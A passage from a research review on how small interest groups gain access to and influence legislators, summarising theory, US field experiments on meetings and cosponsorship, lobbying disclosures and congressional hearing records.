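In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler (2008) tested the theory on a 1997 rule in which the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limits on smog and soot. Industry opposed the rule, and health and environmental groups defended it. Hall and Miler interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists and asked each how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee. They then counted the arguments each member made for or against the rule in five hearings and in letters to the agency.

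Lobbyists on both sides mostly contacted their allies. Those for the rule had more than twice as many contacts with allies as with uncommitted members, and over four times as many as with opponents. For industry lobbyists, the ratios were over three to one and almost six to one. Hall and Miler could identify the allies because the health and environmental coalition had privately rated the members more than a month before lobbying began.

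Members who had more contact with friendly lobbyists were more active. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical environmentally minded member of one of the responsible subcommittees would make about one argument for the rule with no such contacts and almost four with thirty. Lobbying of uncommitted or opposed members had no detectable effect, and neither did industry's campaign donations. One lobbyist described "panic calls" just before hearings from young staffers who needed questions for their members to ask.

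If the lobbying caused the extra arguments, it counts as influence even though no member changed sides. The estimates are based on one unusually prominent rule and on lobbyists' memories of whom they had called. Lobbyists may also have sought out members they expected to be active anyway. Hall and Miler ran two statistical tests for this and found no sign that it distorted the results, but tests on only 51 members can easily miss a real bias.

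Industry had about twice as many contacts with members as the health and environmental groups did. It contacted nine members thirty times or more, while those groups contacted only one member more than thirty times. The small groups had gained access and had some effect, but they had much less help to give.

### When both sides plan ahead

In Hall and Deardorff's theory, groups simply help legislators who agree with them. In Ellis and Groll's 2018 model, the group and the legislator each try to get the most out of the other. The legislator must choose between a reform and the status quo without knowing which is right, while the group wants the reform either way. The group can first pay for evidence, then the legislator can pay for a study, and finally the group can help cover the cost of enacting the reform.

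Suppose, for illustration, that the right decision is worth 10 to the legislator, enacting the reform subtracts 2, and a study subtracts 1 and is correct four times in five. In the model, a legislator who is less than about 39 percent sure that the reform is right keeps the status quo without a study, and one who is more than about 77 percent sure enacts the reform without a study. In between, the legislator commissions a study and follows it. If no study were possible, the legislator would enact the reform once 60 percent sure.

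If the office can afford the study or the reform but not both, in the model it studies in more cases, because it expects the group to make up the shortfall if the study favours reform. A poor group that has spent its money on evidence cannot do this, and the office, knowing that, decides without a study of its own. The poor group then has to bring the legislator only to 60 percent, while a rich one would have to get past 77 percent to avoid a study that might go against it. Having little money is a disadvantage when the group's evidence is too weak to bring the legislator even to 60 percent, because nobody can then pay for both another study and the reform.

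This implies that an office too busy to check a very small group's claims may act on them anyway. That helps the group but leads to a worse decision if the group is wrong. However, the model includes only one group, so no rival can point out its mistakes.

Ellis and Groll also disagree with Hall and Deardorff about whom groups approach. In their model, a group may first give evidence to a sceptical legislator, then help to enact the reform only once that legislator supports it. A researcher who looked only at the end of the process would see the group helping an ally and might miss the earlier persuasion. Hall and Miler avoided this problem in the clean-air case because they had ratings from before the lobbying.

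Even a strong ally may be unable to persuade other legislators. In *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025), a group can share its evidence publicly or show it privately to one legislator, who may then endorse the reform to colleagues. The private meeting helps only if the legislator is close enough to the group to be open to persuasion and close enough to the middle of the legislature for colleagues to trust the endorsement. A legislator who agrees with the group on everything may be too far from the middle, and then the meeting adds nothing to what the group could have achieved at a public hearing. A small group might want its keenest ally to draft a bill, but it might do better with a moderate when it needs to win over a committee.

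### Other reasons for opening the door

An office may agree to a meeting simply because the information is free and no constituents are asking about the subject. A member who knows nothing about a technology risks little by listening for half an hour and might avoid embarrassment later. The staff need not share the group's aim, and they may do nothing afterwards.

The Niskanen Center, a think tank that lobbies legislators itself, lists other reasons for offices to listen to groups without money or activists. Groups can show how key constituencies might react to a proposal, identify useful academic work, and supply respectable arguments for what a politician already wants to do. It cites the political scientist Matt Grossmann, who reviewed histories of American domestic policy since 1945 and found that historians credited advocacy organisations with influence in 33.8 percent of significant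 policy changes and business interests in 19.8 percent. They named a group's advantage in resources as a cause in only 1.7 percent. These figures leave out proposals that failed, and historians may notice a public campaign more readily than a company's private lobbying.

Some members want to lead on a new subject. On tax or health care, a junior member has to defer to colleagues with decades of experience, but on a new technology they may be able to introduce the first bill. To do so they need a proposal, a speech and some experts, and a small group may be the quickest source of all three. Hall and Deardorff's theory covers this case if the member already cared about the issue. If the member mainly wanted to be first, another group with a different proposal might have helped them just as much.

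Personal connections are a different explanation. Ellis and Groll's *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), a review of theoretical work, describes lobbyists, many of them former staffers or politicians, as intermediaries who offer interest groups their contacts with policymakers. It cites research by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014), who found that lobbyists tend to follow their political contacts and take up new issues when those contacts change committees. An expert who only wanted to supply knowledge would be more likely to stay with the same subject.

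Connections can also make information more believable. Groll and Ellis (2016) show how repeated dealings can give a policymaker reason to trust information that nobody can verify. A new group has no such history, but it may be able to rely on someone else's by hiring a former staffer or bringing along a professor whose reputation the office can look up.

Outside organisations sometimes pay people to work inside an office. Many American offices take such fellows, usually for about a year. Ellis and Groll cite German reports of lobbies lending employees to understaffed ministries. A loaned employee is the most direct form of subsidy, since the office gets more staff hours. But the employee may also help decide which issues to spend those hours on and whose emails to answer. A small group may therefore get a meeting because a fellow already knows its staff, even if its expertise seems to be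 the reason.

These explanations imply different outcomes. If a group is subsidising an ally, the member should do more on the issue after the meetings begin, and less if the help stops. If the office was only curious, its work on the issue should change little after the meetings. If access depends on a personal connection, it should move with the person, so a group that loses a well-connected employee should lose meetings even if its expertise is unchanged.

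## Field experiments on who gets a meeting and what it changes

Meeting records can't easily show why an office agreed to see a group. Because groups give mostly to legislators who already agree with them, donors would get more meetings even if no office cared about the money. Field experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning requests to offices. The groups of offices receiving each request are then alike on average, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the request.

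The experiments below all took place in the United States. Some measured access, such as whether an office replied and who came to the meeting. Others measured influence by checking whether legislators later supported a bill.

### Donors and constituents in the House

The best-known test of money and access is Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign organisation with about 3.5 million members that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. They chose all the House members of one party who had not yet formally added their names to the bill as cosponsors, 191 in total. In each district CREDO recruited about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns. It then emailed the legislator's scheduler to ask for 30 minutes with the legislator, in person or by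 phone from the local office. If the legislator was busy, the group would accept a meeting with the chief of staff, a legislative assistant or the district director.

Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into threes with similar voting records, seniority and districts, and picked one office from each three at random. Schedulers in those 64 offices read that the people asking for a meeting were "local campaign donors", while schedulers in the other 127 read that they were "local constituents". CREDO sent a single reminder if nobody had answered after three working days. The people were donors in every district, so the only difference was whether the staff knew. The email did not include the names of the candidates they had supported, though some staff may have assumed their own member was one of them.

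| Most senior person who agreed to meet | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Any senior official (legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above) | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

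Each row includes the meetings in the rows above it. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. At one point in their article, Kalla and Broockman describe 56.7 and 51.6 percent as the shares of offices that scheduled a meeting, but their table shows that these are the shares that did not schedule one.

Offices that knew they were dealing with donors were only slightly more likely to agree to a meeting, and that difference could easily be due to chance. They were much more likely to offer somebody senior. Twelve of the 64 offices did so, compared with seven of the other 127, a ratio of more than three to one. That ratio is a rough estimate because the counts are small, but the wording probably had some effect on seniority. The counts for meetings with the member in person are five and three, and chance is a more plausible explanation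 for that difference than for the one in seniority.

It isn't clear why donors got better access. An office may hope for a donation, or want to discourage someone from giving to an opponent. It may also think donors know more about politics or care more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman add that staff could have taken the mention of donors as a sign that CREDO cared more about this bill than about others. In an interview for the Sunlight Foundation's *Does money buy access in Washington?*, they said members in competitive districts, or with a record of raising more money, had not responded more strongly to donors. However, the experiment included so few offices that they could have detected only a large difference.

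Earlier experiments had found no clear advantage for money. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes two by the political scientist Michelle Chin, the first with colleagues. Chin's team gave 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff imaginary requests and asked them to fill in a mock diary. Requests from constituents had a clear advantage, but requests from political action committees did not. Chin's later experiment with 96 staffers had much the same result, and large donors did no better than chance. The staffers knew that researchers were watching and may have wanted to look impartial, whereas the schedulers who opened CREDO's emails were doing their normal work.

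Chin's result about constituents still matters, because everyone in the CREDO experiment was a constituent. The experiment didn't test whether a donor from another state would do better than a local voter who had never donated. A very small group based in the capital may have no members in most districts, in which case it can't truthfully send either version of CREDO's email.

CREDO limited itself to two emails so that it would treat every office alike. Kalla and Broockman told the Sunlight Foundation that a more persistent organisation would probably have got many more meetings, and they warned against reading much into the 43 percent average.

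The experiment provides little evidence about influence. The House never voted on the bill. Nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions among the offices that knew about the donors and those that did not. Several of the nine had offices that never answered CREDO's emails, so they would probably have cosponsored it anyway.

### What a new group can say in its first email

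Some offices would have recognised CREDO's name. *Getting a High Heel in the Door* (Wiener, 2021) tested requests from an invented group that no office could have known, "Women Against Violence and Exploitation". In April 2018 the group, presented as a new organisation of local women, emailed 600 state legislators, half of them women, in eight states to ask for a meeting about helping victims of sex trafficking.

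The email had four versions, each sent to 150 legislators. One simply asked for a meeting. Another mentioned a petition and said how many people in the legislator's district had signed it. Wiener set this number at 0.5 percent of the district's voting population, or 200 people in a district with 40,000 voters. A third version said the group had collected expert information about the legislator's area, and the fourth mentioned both the petition and the information.

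| Version of the email | All who replied | Women legislators | Men legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 37.3% | 52.3% | 23.5% |
| Petition signed by constituents | 54.0% | 53.6% | 53.5% |
| Expert information | 36.0% | 40.7% | 29.7% |
| Petition and information | 46.0% | 46.6% | 42.6% |

Women were more than twice as likely as men to answer the simple request. The petition barely changed women's reply rate but more than doubled men's, which closed the gap. Wiener had expected women to be natural allies of such a group and men to need another reason to reply. Women in office may also answer more email in general, and Wiener did not test this with a group that had a different cause.

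The offer of expert information had no detectable effect. This fits poorly with the theory of lobbying as help to allies, which implies that offering expertise should help a group get a meeting. But with 150 legislators for each version, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Wiener also suggests that offices may have had no reason to trust an unknown organisation's expertise. A staffer has to take a new group's word for its expertise, whereas a number of local signatures is at least easy to understand.

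Wiener counted replies rather than meetings. The group told everyone who replied that it was suspending its work, and Wiener later told the legislators about the experiment. Some of the offices that replied might never have found a time to meet, and nobody knows whether a male legislator who replied because of a petition would have listened as closely as a female legislator who replied without one.

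The sender's name can also affect whether a legislator replies. Magee describes an experiment in which Daniel Butler and David Broockman sent state legislators 4,859 requests for help with registering to vote. Legislators answered 60.5 percent of those signed Jake Mueller and 55.3 percent of those signed DeShawn Jackson. A large organisation can ask many different people to write, but in a group of three the same person may sign every email, and a five-point difference in replies would then affect all of the group's requests.

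Three political scientists at the University of California, Riverside, found no advantage for donors in an experiment on local government. In May 2019 they emailed 1,392 municipalities in five states and asked for every email that a council member had received in the past week. The emails described the sender as either a "frequent voter" or a "frequent political donor". Donors were 1.2 percentage points less likely to get a reply, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Citing the state's freedom of information law, giving the deadline and mentioning a lawyer raised the reply rate by about nine points.

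A records request takes much less of an office's time than a meeting. A clerk can usually handle it without involving the council member, and the law requires an answer. The result therefore doesn't contradict the CREDO experiment, in which donors had a clear advantage only in getting a meeting with someone senior, so money may matter most for the scarcest kind of access.

### Twenty-two meetings and no more support

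Researchers have to follow legislators after the meeting to find out whether access leads to influence. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, did this in four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Real lobbyists worked on real bills, but the researchers randomly chose which legislators received the lobbyists' information.

The first experiment covered 81 members of the lower house of a southern state and 16 bills to help veterans. The lobbyist was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned for a state senator. He still attended meetings of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, led a group that raised money for veterans, and interviewed legislators on a public access television show. The researchers assigned him 24 legislators and four bills to discuss with each. He arranged the meetings himself and met 22 of the 24 in their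 offices.

The lone advocate met 92 percent of his legislators in person, whereas CREDO, with millions of members, met about 4 percent of its 191. The setting explains part of the difference. The southern legislature had few staff, low salaries and sessions of about four months, so a visitor had fewer people to get past. The advocate also knew the legislature and many of its members. Personal connections are one explanation for small groups' access, and here they seem to have been enough without money or a large organisation.

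Meetings with the advocate did not make legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills. Legislators who received no briefing cosponsored 16.3 percent of the time, and those assigned to the advocate did so 13.5 percent of the time. The researchers also assigned 29 other legislators to a Veterans' Caucus staffer. He met 25 of them and gave them the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7 percent of the time.

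That last figure probably overstates how persuasive the staffer was, because by chance he had to discuss two popular bills unusually often. When Camp and colleagues compared legislators' support for the same bills, his advantage fell from more than ten points to four.

| Experiment | Who provided the information | Control group's support | Support with information | Adjusted difference, in points (standard error) |
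|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, southern state, 16 veterans' bills | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| The same experiment | Legislative staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| 2016, northern state, two education budget items | A college's lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 2017, northern state, the same two items | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
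| 2018, northern state, student aid | President of a trade association, by email | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate. For the advocate, that is between a fall of about five points and a rise of about three, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. For the staffer, it is between a fall of about two points and a rise of about ten. Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information can influence legislators when it comes from a nonpartisan staffer. Zelizer's finding the year before that this staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points supports this conclusion, but the 2016 result alone is not statistically clear.

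The other three experiments did not include a meeting, so they are weaker tests of what one can do. In 2016 and 2017 the college's lobbyist asked every legislator in the study to tweet in support of two budget items, and sent some of them a one-page research report. These two experiments therefore test only whether the report added anything to the request. It did not, and legislators who received reports in both years were no more supportive than those who received none. In 2018 the legislators in the control group heard nothing from the trade association's president, but dozens of colleges were already lobbying for the same programme. Very few legislators tweeted in any of the three experiments, so a small change in support would have been hard to detect.

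### Why access may not have led to influence

Of the four results, the advocate's is the most useful for judging small groups because it is the clearest case of someone who found access easy but had no visible influence. There are several possible reasons for this.

The bills already existed when the lobbyist arrived. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to help by drafting, planning and finding votes, and much of this happens before members decide whether to cosponsor a bill. Camp and colleagues agree that lobbying may matter more when legislators are choosing issues or writing the text. A group working on a new technology often has its first meetings before there is any bill.

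He also met legislators chosen at random. A real lobbyist would have spent most of the time with allies, and in the 1997 clean-air fight lobbying had a detectable effect only on members who were already friendly. An average over a random sample can hide an effect on a few allies, or mix gains among some legislators with losses among others. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that information persuades legislators in general than against the idea that it helps supporters do more.

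Legislators may have discounted what he told them because they knew what he wanted. A standard result in formal models of advice is that listeners learn little from a speaker whose goals are far from their own. The staffer may have been easier to believe. On a new technology, legislators may have no trusted staffer to compare with the outside group. That could make the group more influential, or it could leave legislators with nobody they believe.

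Camp and colleagues also mention the "piranha problem", a statistical argument that many different factors cannot all have large, independent and consistent effects on the same behaviour. Party leaders, voters, newspapers and dozens of lobbyists all try to change what a legislator does. If each of them usually succeeded, legislators would constantly change their minds. Most attempts must therefore fail, and a group that counts its meetings as successes will overestimate its influence.

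The lack of other lobbyists doesn't seem to have helped the advocate. The researchers say that nobody else was lobbying on the veterans' bills, and some of the bills were hard choices. One would have cut income tax for disabled veterans at a cost to the state. Another encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off, and business groups opposed it. A very small group that arrives early on a new issue may also be the only one lobbying, but in this case that was not enough.

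### Dinners, phone calls and polls

Other experimenters have found influence, usually when they changed where the request was made or who made it. In *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm randomly divided all the members of the California legislature into three groups. It asked one third to meet in their Capitol offices and another third to meet in a local restaurant, and did not contact the rest. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staffer to support a state policy and say so on social media.

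In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the same researchers report that legislators in the restaurant group were more than 25 percentage points more likely to support the policy publicly than those in either of the other groups. The office meetings seem to have had no more effect than no contact. Camp and colleagues put the effect of lobbying in this experiment at 12 points, so its direction is more certain than its size. The groups were also small, at about 40 legislators each, because California has only 120.

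The restaurant meetings had the least effect on legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's, and more on those who had taken similar positions before. This fits the view that lobbying mostly makes allies more active. The researchers suggest that people are in a better mood and aren't interrupted away from the office, and that lobbyists use a social setting to signal that a request is important. A very small group can afford to buy a legislator dinner, but it still has to persuade them to come. The firm in the experiment already lobbied these legislators, so a new organisation might get fewer acceptances.

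Phone calls from constituents have increased legislators' support for bills in experiments, while calls from an interest group have not. Camp and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan (2020) in which a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Bergan (2015) reports a clearer result from Michigan in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*. Bergan and Richard Cole worked with an anti-bullying group and randomly varied which of 148 legislators received calls from constituents about a school safety bill. A call made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

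According to Magee, the legislators in Michigan received 22, 33, 65 or no calls, and those who received 65 were no more supportive than those who received 22. This is encouraging for a group with few supporters, as long as some of them live in the right districts, because 22 callers in each of ten districts is only 220 people. Bergan and Cole connect the result to the bill's low profile, since a legislator who has heard nothing about a subject may treat any call as news. Once an issue is well known and every office gets hundreds of calls, 22 more would presumably make less difference.

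Magee reports that in an earlier experiment by Bergan, supporters of smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire emailed a randomly chosen part of a group of 120 state legislators. The legislators they emailed voted their way significantly more often than the others in two important votes. In both states, the group had influence without needing a meeting, like the letter-writing campaign that preceded the UK's climate change law.

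Information about constituents' opinions can also change how legislators vote. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the legislature, and the legislators who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. These legislators received information about their own voters, whereas the advocate for veterans had offered facts about policy. Few offices will know what their district thinks about a new technology, so a small group that can pay for good local polling has something to offer. But if voters are uninterested or opposed, an accurate poll could move legislators away from the group.

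### What carries over to very small groups

The finding that transfers best is that legislators' offices care about constituents. Chin's mock diaries, Wiener's emails, and the calls in Michigan all support it, although their methods and measures differed. For a very small group, a few local supporters may therefore be more useful than another page of analysis, at least for getting a reply from an office with no prior interest in the subject.

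The evidence on donors is narrower because it comes from one experiment, in which 12 of 64 offices offered a meeting with someone senior. Donors did not have the same advantage in the mock diaries or the records requests, though neither involved a real request for a meeting. Donors probably improve a group's chances of meeting senior people in Congress, but the exact ratio is less certain. Very small groups with wealthy backers might benefit if those backers also give to politicians, but none of these experiments tested a group's funders. The donors in the 2013 experiment were ordinary members who lived nearby.

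The experiments provide the least evidence on the effect of a group's size. CREDO could find a dozen willing donors near each of 191 offices, which few organisations of any staff size can do. The trade association and the college had established relationships with legislators. Wiener's group looked small and new, but every legislator heard from it, so there was no larger group for comparison. The veterans' advocate was about as small as a lobby can be, but his access may have come from years of acquaintance.

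The subjects were also familiar. Legislators know what a veterans' benefit or a college grant is, even if they don't know the details of the programme. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect experts to be more visible when officials know very little about a subject. Wiener's null result on expertise and the failure of the college's research reports could therefore hold for ordinary bills but not for new technologies. But offices might also be even less willing to trust a stranger when they can't check the claims.

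Most state legislators have fewer staff than members of Congress, and many see far fewer lobbyists than a committee chair in Washington does, so the advocate's 22 meetings are a poor guide to how many he would have got in Congress. His lack of influence could carry over more easily than his access, since members of Congress have at least as many competing sources of advice as state legislators do.

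### An experiment on size and timing

None of these researchers randomly varied group size or the urgency of the issue. They would have to vary both in an experiment to find out whether small groups are at a disadvantage and whether that disadvantage shrinks during a policy window.

A small group could copy CREDO's method of including or leaving out a true fact by sending the same request to every office but telling only half of them, chosen at random, that it has five employees. This would isolate the effect of knowing the group's size, although a careful staffer could look it up. Alternatively, a small group and a large one that want the same thing could agree on one email, and researchers could randomly choose which group sends it to each office. The two groups would differ in reputation and politics as well as size, so the study would need several pairs. Both designs use real organisations,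 so no office would waste time on a group that doesn't exist.

Researchers cannot randomise when a policy window opens, but they can randomly assign some offices to receive emails during a quiet period and others to receive them once a window opens. They would have to define an opening in advance, for example as a certain number of hearings or news stories about the technology within a month. If the theory of policy windows is right about small groups, the gap in access between small and large organisations should be narrower in the second round. An election or a scandal could change offices' behaviour at the same time, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different technologies and in different states.

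If 43 percent of offices agree to meet the small group and 53 percent the large one, researchers need about 390 offices for each group, or 780 altogether, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. To detect a ten-point change in that gap from the quiet period to the window, they need roughly four times as many, about 3,100. Congress has only 535 voting members, so the experiment would have to take place in the state legislatures, which have more than 7,000.

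Measuring influence would be harder still. The researchers would need another set of offices that neither group contacted, and would have to record what every legislator did over the following year, including cosponsorship, amendments, questions at hearings and public statements. If a meeting makes legislators ten percentage points more likely to act, but only half the invited offices hold one, the difference between invited and uninvited offices is five points. Detecting that takes about four times as many offices as detecting ten. The researchers should also record which legislators are likely allies before anyone sends an email, so that they can tell whether a group persuaded anybody or only helped legislators who already agreed.

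Staff in neighbouring offices talk to each other. If a legislator who met the small group tells colleagues about the meeting, the uninvited offices are affected too, and the experiment will underestimate the group's influence. Assigning whole legislatures to be contacted or left alone would reduce the problem, but there are only 50 states, and some would already be debating the technology.

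## Lobbying records, hearing lists and surveys of staff

Field experiments show how offices respond to a particular request, but not how often very small groups normally get access. The veterans' advocate who met 22 legislators may be typical of small lobbies or a rare exception. Lobbying registers, hearing lists and surveys cover thousands of organisations and could help show which, but they usually sort organisations by type, such as company, trade association or nonprofit, and not by number of staff.

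### A random sample of lobbying

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a study of who wins in Washington, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) object that much research on lobbying relies on "captivating examples" that are not typical. They wanted a random sample of everything lobbyists were working on, including issues that nobody else had noticed, but no list of such issues exists.

The researchers began with the reports that organisations file under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act. An organisation files a separate section for each policy area in which it lobbies, so picking sections at random made the busiest organisations the most likely to be selected. The researchers then asked one of the organisation's own lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. An organisation with 100 current issues therefore contributed only one.

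The study covered 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. Congress held no hearing on 35 of them, and more than 70 percent had no television coverage. A researcher who started from well-known laws would have missed most of these issues.

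In each interview, the researchers asked who the major players were. Citizen groups, which promote a cause without representing a business or profession, made up 26 percent of the organisations named, and individual businesses 14 percent. Yet in 1996 businesses filed more than 40 percent of federal lobbying registrations, and citizen groups only about 14 percent. People in Washington evidently took citizen groups more seriously than their share of registrations would suggest.

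This is good evidence that groups with little money often become prominent. The citizen groups that interviewees named spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with more than $1 million for corporations. But many of these citizen groups were large national organisations. Interviewees also named only groups they had already noticed, so the study's count of groups is selected on success, although its choice of issues is not.

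The researchers also counted the government officials who wanted the same outcome as each organisation. Citizen groups averaged 3.2 such allies among ordinary members of Congress and agency officials, compared with 2.4 for corporations. Among party leaders and the White House, citizen groups averaged 0.33 and corporations 0.74. These figures do not measure access directly, because an official can share a group's aim without ever meeting it. They are consistent with the experiment in which donors were only a little more likely to get a meeting at all, but much more likely to get one with someone senior.

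### Money and the status quo

Baumgartner and colleagues counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one side, even if they did not work together. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent. According to the book's synopsis, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

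One reason is that rich and poor organisations often want the same thing. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign against a 3 percent excise tax and recruited consumer groups to make the campaign more sympathetic. Another reason is that a powerful campaign prompts its opponents to organise. Existing policy may also reflect victories that wealthy interests won years earlier, which a study of current disputes would not count.

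Money made more difference when the researchers compared each side's resources with its opponents'. Sides seeking change had a 17 percent chance of some success within two years if they were in the poorest fifth on this measure and a 32 percent chance if they were in the richest fifth, though the effect had disappeared after four years. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. The much richer side won six of the seven where it was defending existing policy and five of the twelve where it was seeking change.

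The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a few entrenched groups may have real influence even if total spending on the two sides cancels out. The 2009 study therefore shows that a very small group may win if it has the right allies, not that it can expect to do as well as a large one.

ACT UP, an AIDS campaign with no lobbyists and, according to its website, no paid staff, wanted African countries to be able to get generic AIDS drugs without paying licence fees to the original manufacturers. The drug companies' trade association opposed this, but many other citizen groups supported it. Congress dropped the measure from a trade bill, and President Clinton then introduced it by executive order. ACT UP was on the winning side, but this doesn't show whether its involvement changed the result.

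Presidents had more effect than any group. When the administration opposed a change, the estimated chance that its supporters would achieve anything within two years fell from 24 to 6 percent. Most efforts failed anyway. Policy had not changed on 68 of the issues after two years, and it still had not changed on 58 after four. The changes that did occur were significant on 27 issues and modest on only 13, which fits the pattern of long stability and sudden jumps.

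Even when a new technology has no established policy, the lack of rules is itself a status quo, and companies that benefit from it have a reason to defend it. A small group asking for new rules may therefore get meetings early and still face the same poor odds as a group trying to overturn an existing policy.

### Who testifies in Congress

Hearing lists are a more direct record of access, because every witness listed has testified to a committee. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings held to explore a subject before the committee took up a bill.

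| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses | When House committees call relatively more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency officials | 25.0% | Before there is a bill |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | When considering a bill |
| Corporations | 8.9% | Before there is a bill |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | Before there is a bill |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | When considering a bill |
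| Labour unions | 2.3% | When considering a bill |

Ban and colleagues attribute the pattern to what committees need at each stage. In *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), a summary of their later book, they argue that members are more open to different views before they have a position to defend. Once there is a bill, committees want to know who will support or oppose it, so they call organisations that speak for many people.

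This partly supports the prediction that experts get access early, though nonprofits had no such advantage. A small group that members regard as a source of research should have its best chance at exploratory hearings, but companies will be there too. Committees also called relatively more researchers when one party controlled the House and the other the White House, apparently because they were less willing to rely on the president's officials.

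None of these categories measures size. Ban and colleagues give the Environmental Defense Fund, a large organisation, as an example of a nonprofit, but they might count a group of three people as a nonprofit, a think tank or a trade association. There are also fewer chances to testify, as recent Congresses have heard roughly a fifth as many witnesses as those of the late 1970s.

The House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment. After the office closed in 1995, the share of researchers among their witnesses fell by at least 24 percent compared with other committees. The share should have risen if the committees had replaced the lost expertise with outside advice. Ban and colleagues think the office had helped committees find suitable scientists and judge between them.

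Only two committees provide this evidence, and the same reforms cut committee staff throughout the House. Still, it suggests that a legislature with little expertise may not automatically turn to outsiders, because somebody has to know whom to invite. A small group could help by suggesting credible witnesses, even if it is not invited to testify itself. At the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, many of the witnesses listed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) were professors or came from technology companies.

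Groups that can't get a hearing seat can still write to the committee. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) studied 1,914 California bills related to the effects of climate change in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* The state's committees list the organisations that send letters for or against each bill, so the study could include many that rarely or never lobby. Bills with letters from a more diverse range of organisations were more likely to get through committee, especially when established environmental groups lobbied little or not at all.

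This report does not count a letter as access, but letters are one of the few kinds of contact for which records include many small groups. The result may partly reflect which bills attract letters, since a bill with broad appeal would draw a wider range of supporters and pass more easily anyway.

### Contacts, donations and connections

Ordinary US lobbying reports do not list which legislators a lobbyist contacted (de Figueiredo and Richter 2013, *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*). Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, lobbyists for foreign governments and other foreign clients have to disclose more, including their contacts with officials and their campaign contributions.

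Liu (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, trained a computer model to find requests for access to members of Congress in these reports from 1998 to 2019 and classify each as successful or unsuccessful. Lobbyists sent almost all their requests to legislators they had given money to. Those who had given were more likely to succeed, and more likely to reach the member instead of staff, but only if they and the legislator belonged to the same party and had similar politics.

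Liu does not claim that the money caused the access. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You 2014) reports related work by You and Karam Kang that makes it look unlikely that donations simply buy access. Past contributions predicted contacts much better than current ones, especially in the House. Only about 4 percent of contacts came within 30 days of a contribution, and You and Kang found no evidence that these contributions started the relationship. Donations may do more to maintain a friendship between a lobbyist and a legislator than to begin one.

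Lobbyists' income is another measure of the value of their connections. De Figueiredo and Richter's review describes a study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues of former Senate staffers who became lobbyists. Their revenue fell by 23 percent when the senator they had worked for left office. Their expertise had presumably not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The review also reports some evidence that expertise matters, since lobbyists who specialise in an issue are more likely to reach politicians of the other party.

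These findings apply only loosely to very small groups, since foreign governments hire professional lobbyists and most campaigners do not. A new group with no record of donations and no former staffers lacks both advantages found in the disclosures. It also competes for very little of legislators' time. Liu cites a congressional commission's estimate from the late 1970s that House members spent 1.1 percent of their working week with interest groups, which is about 40 minutes in a sixty-hour week.

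### What staff say and what offices do

Researchers can also ask staff whom they listen to. Every two years *Fortune* magazine surveyed legislators, congressional staff, White House aides and lobbyists to produce the "Power 25", a list of the most powerful lobbying organisations. Baumgartner and colleagues counted how many of these organisations were on each side of their 98 issues. The number barely correlated with success, partly because organisations on the list opposed each other on 17 issues. A reputation for power among staff is therefore a poor guide to influence, though it may well make staff more likely to return an organisation's calls.

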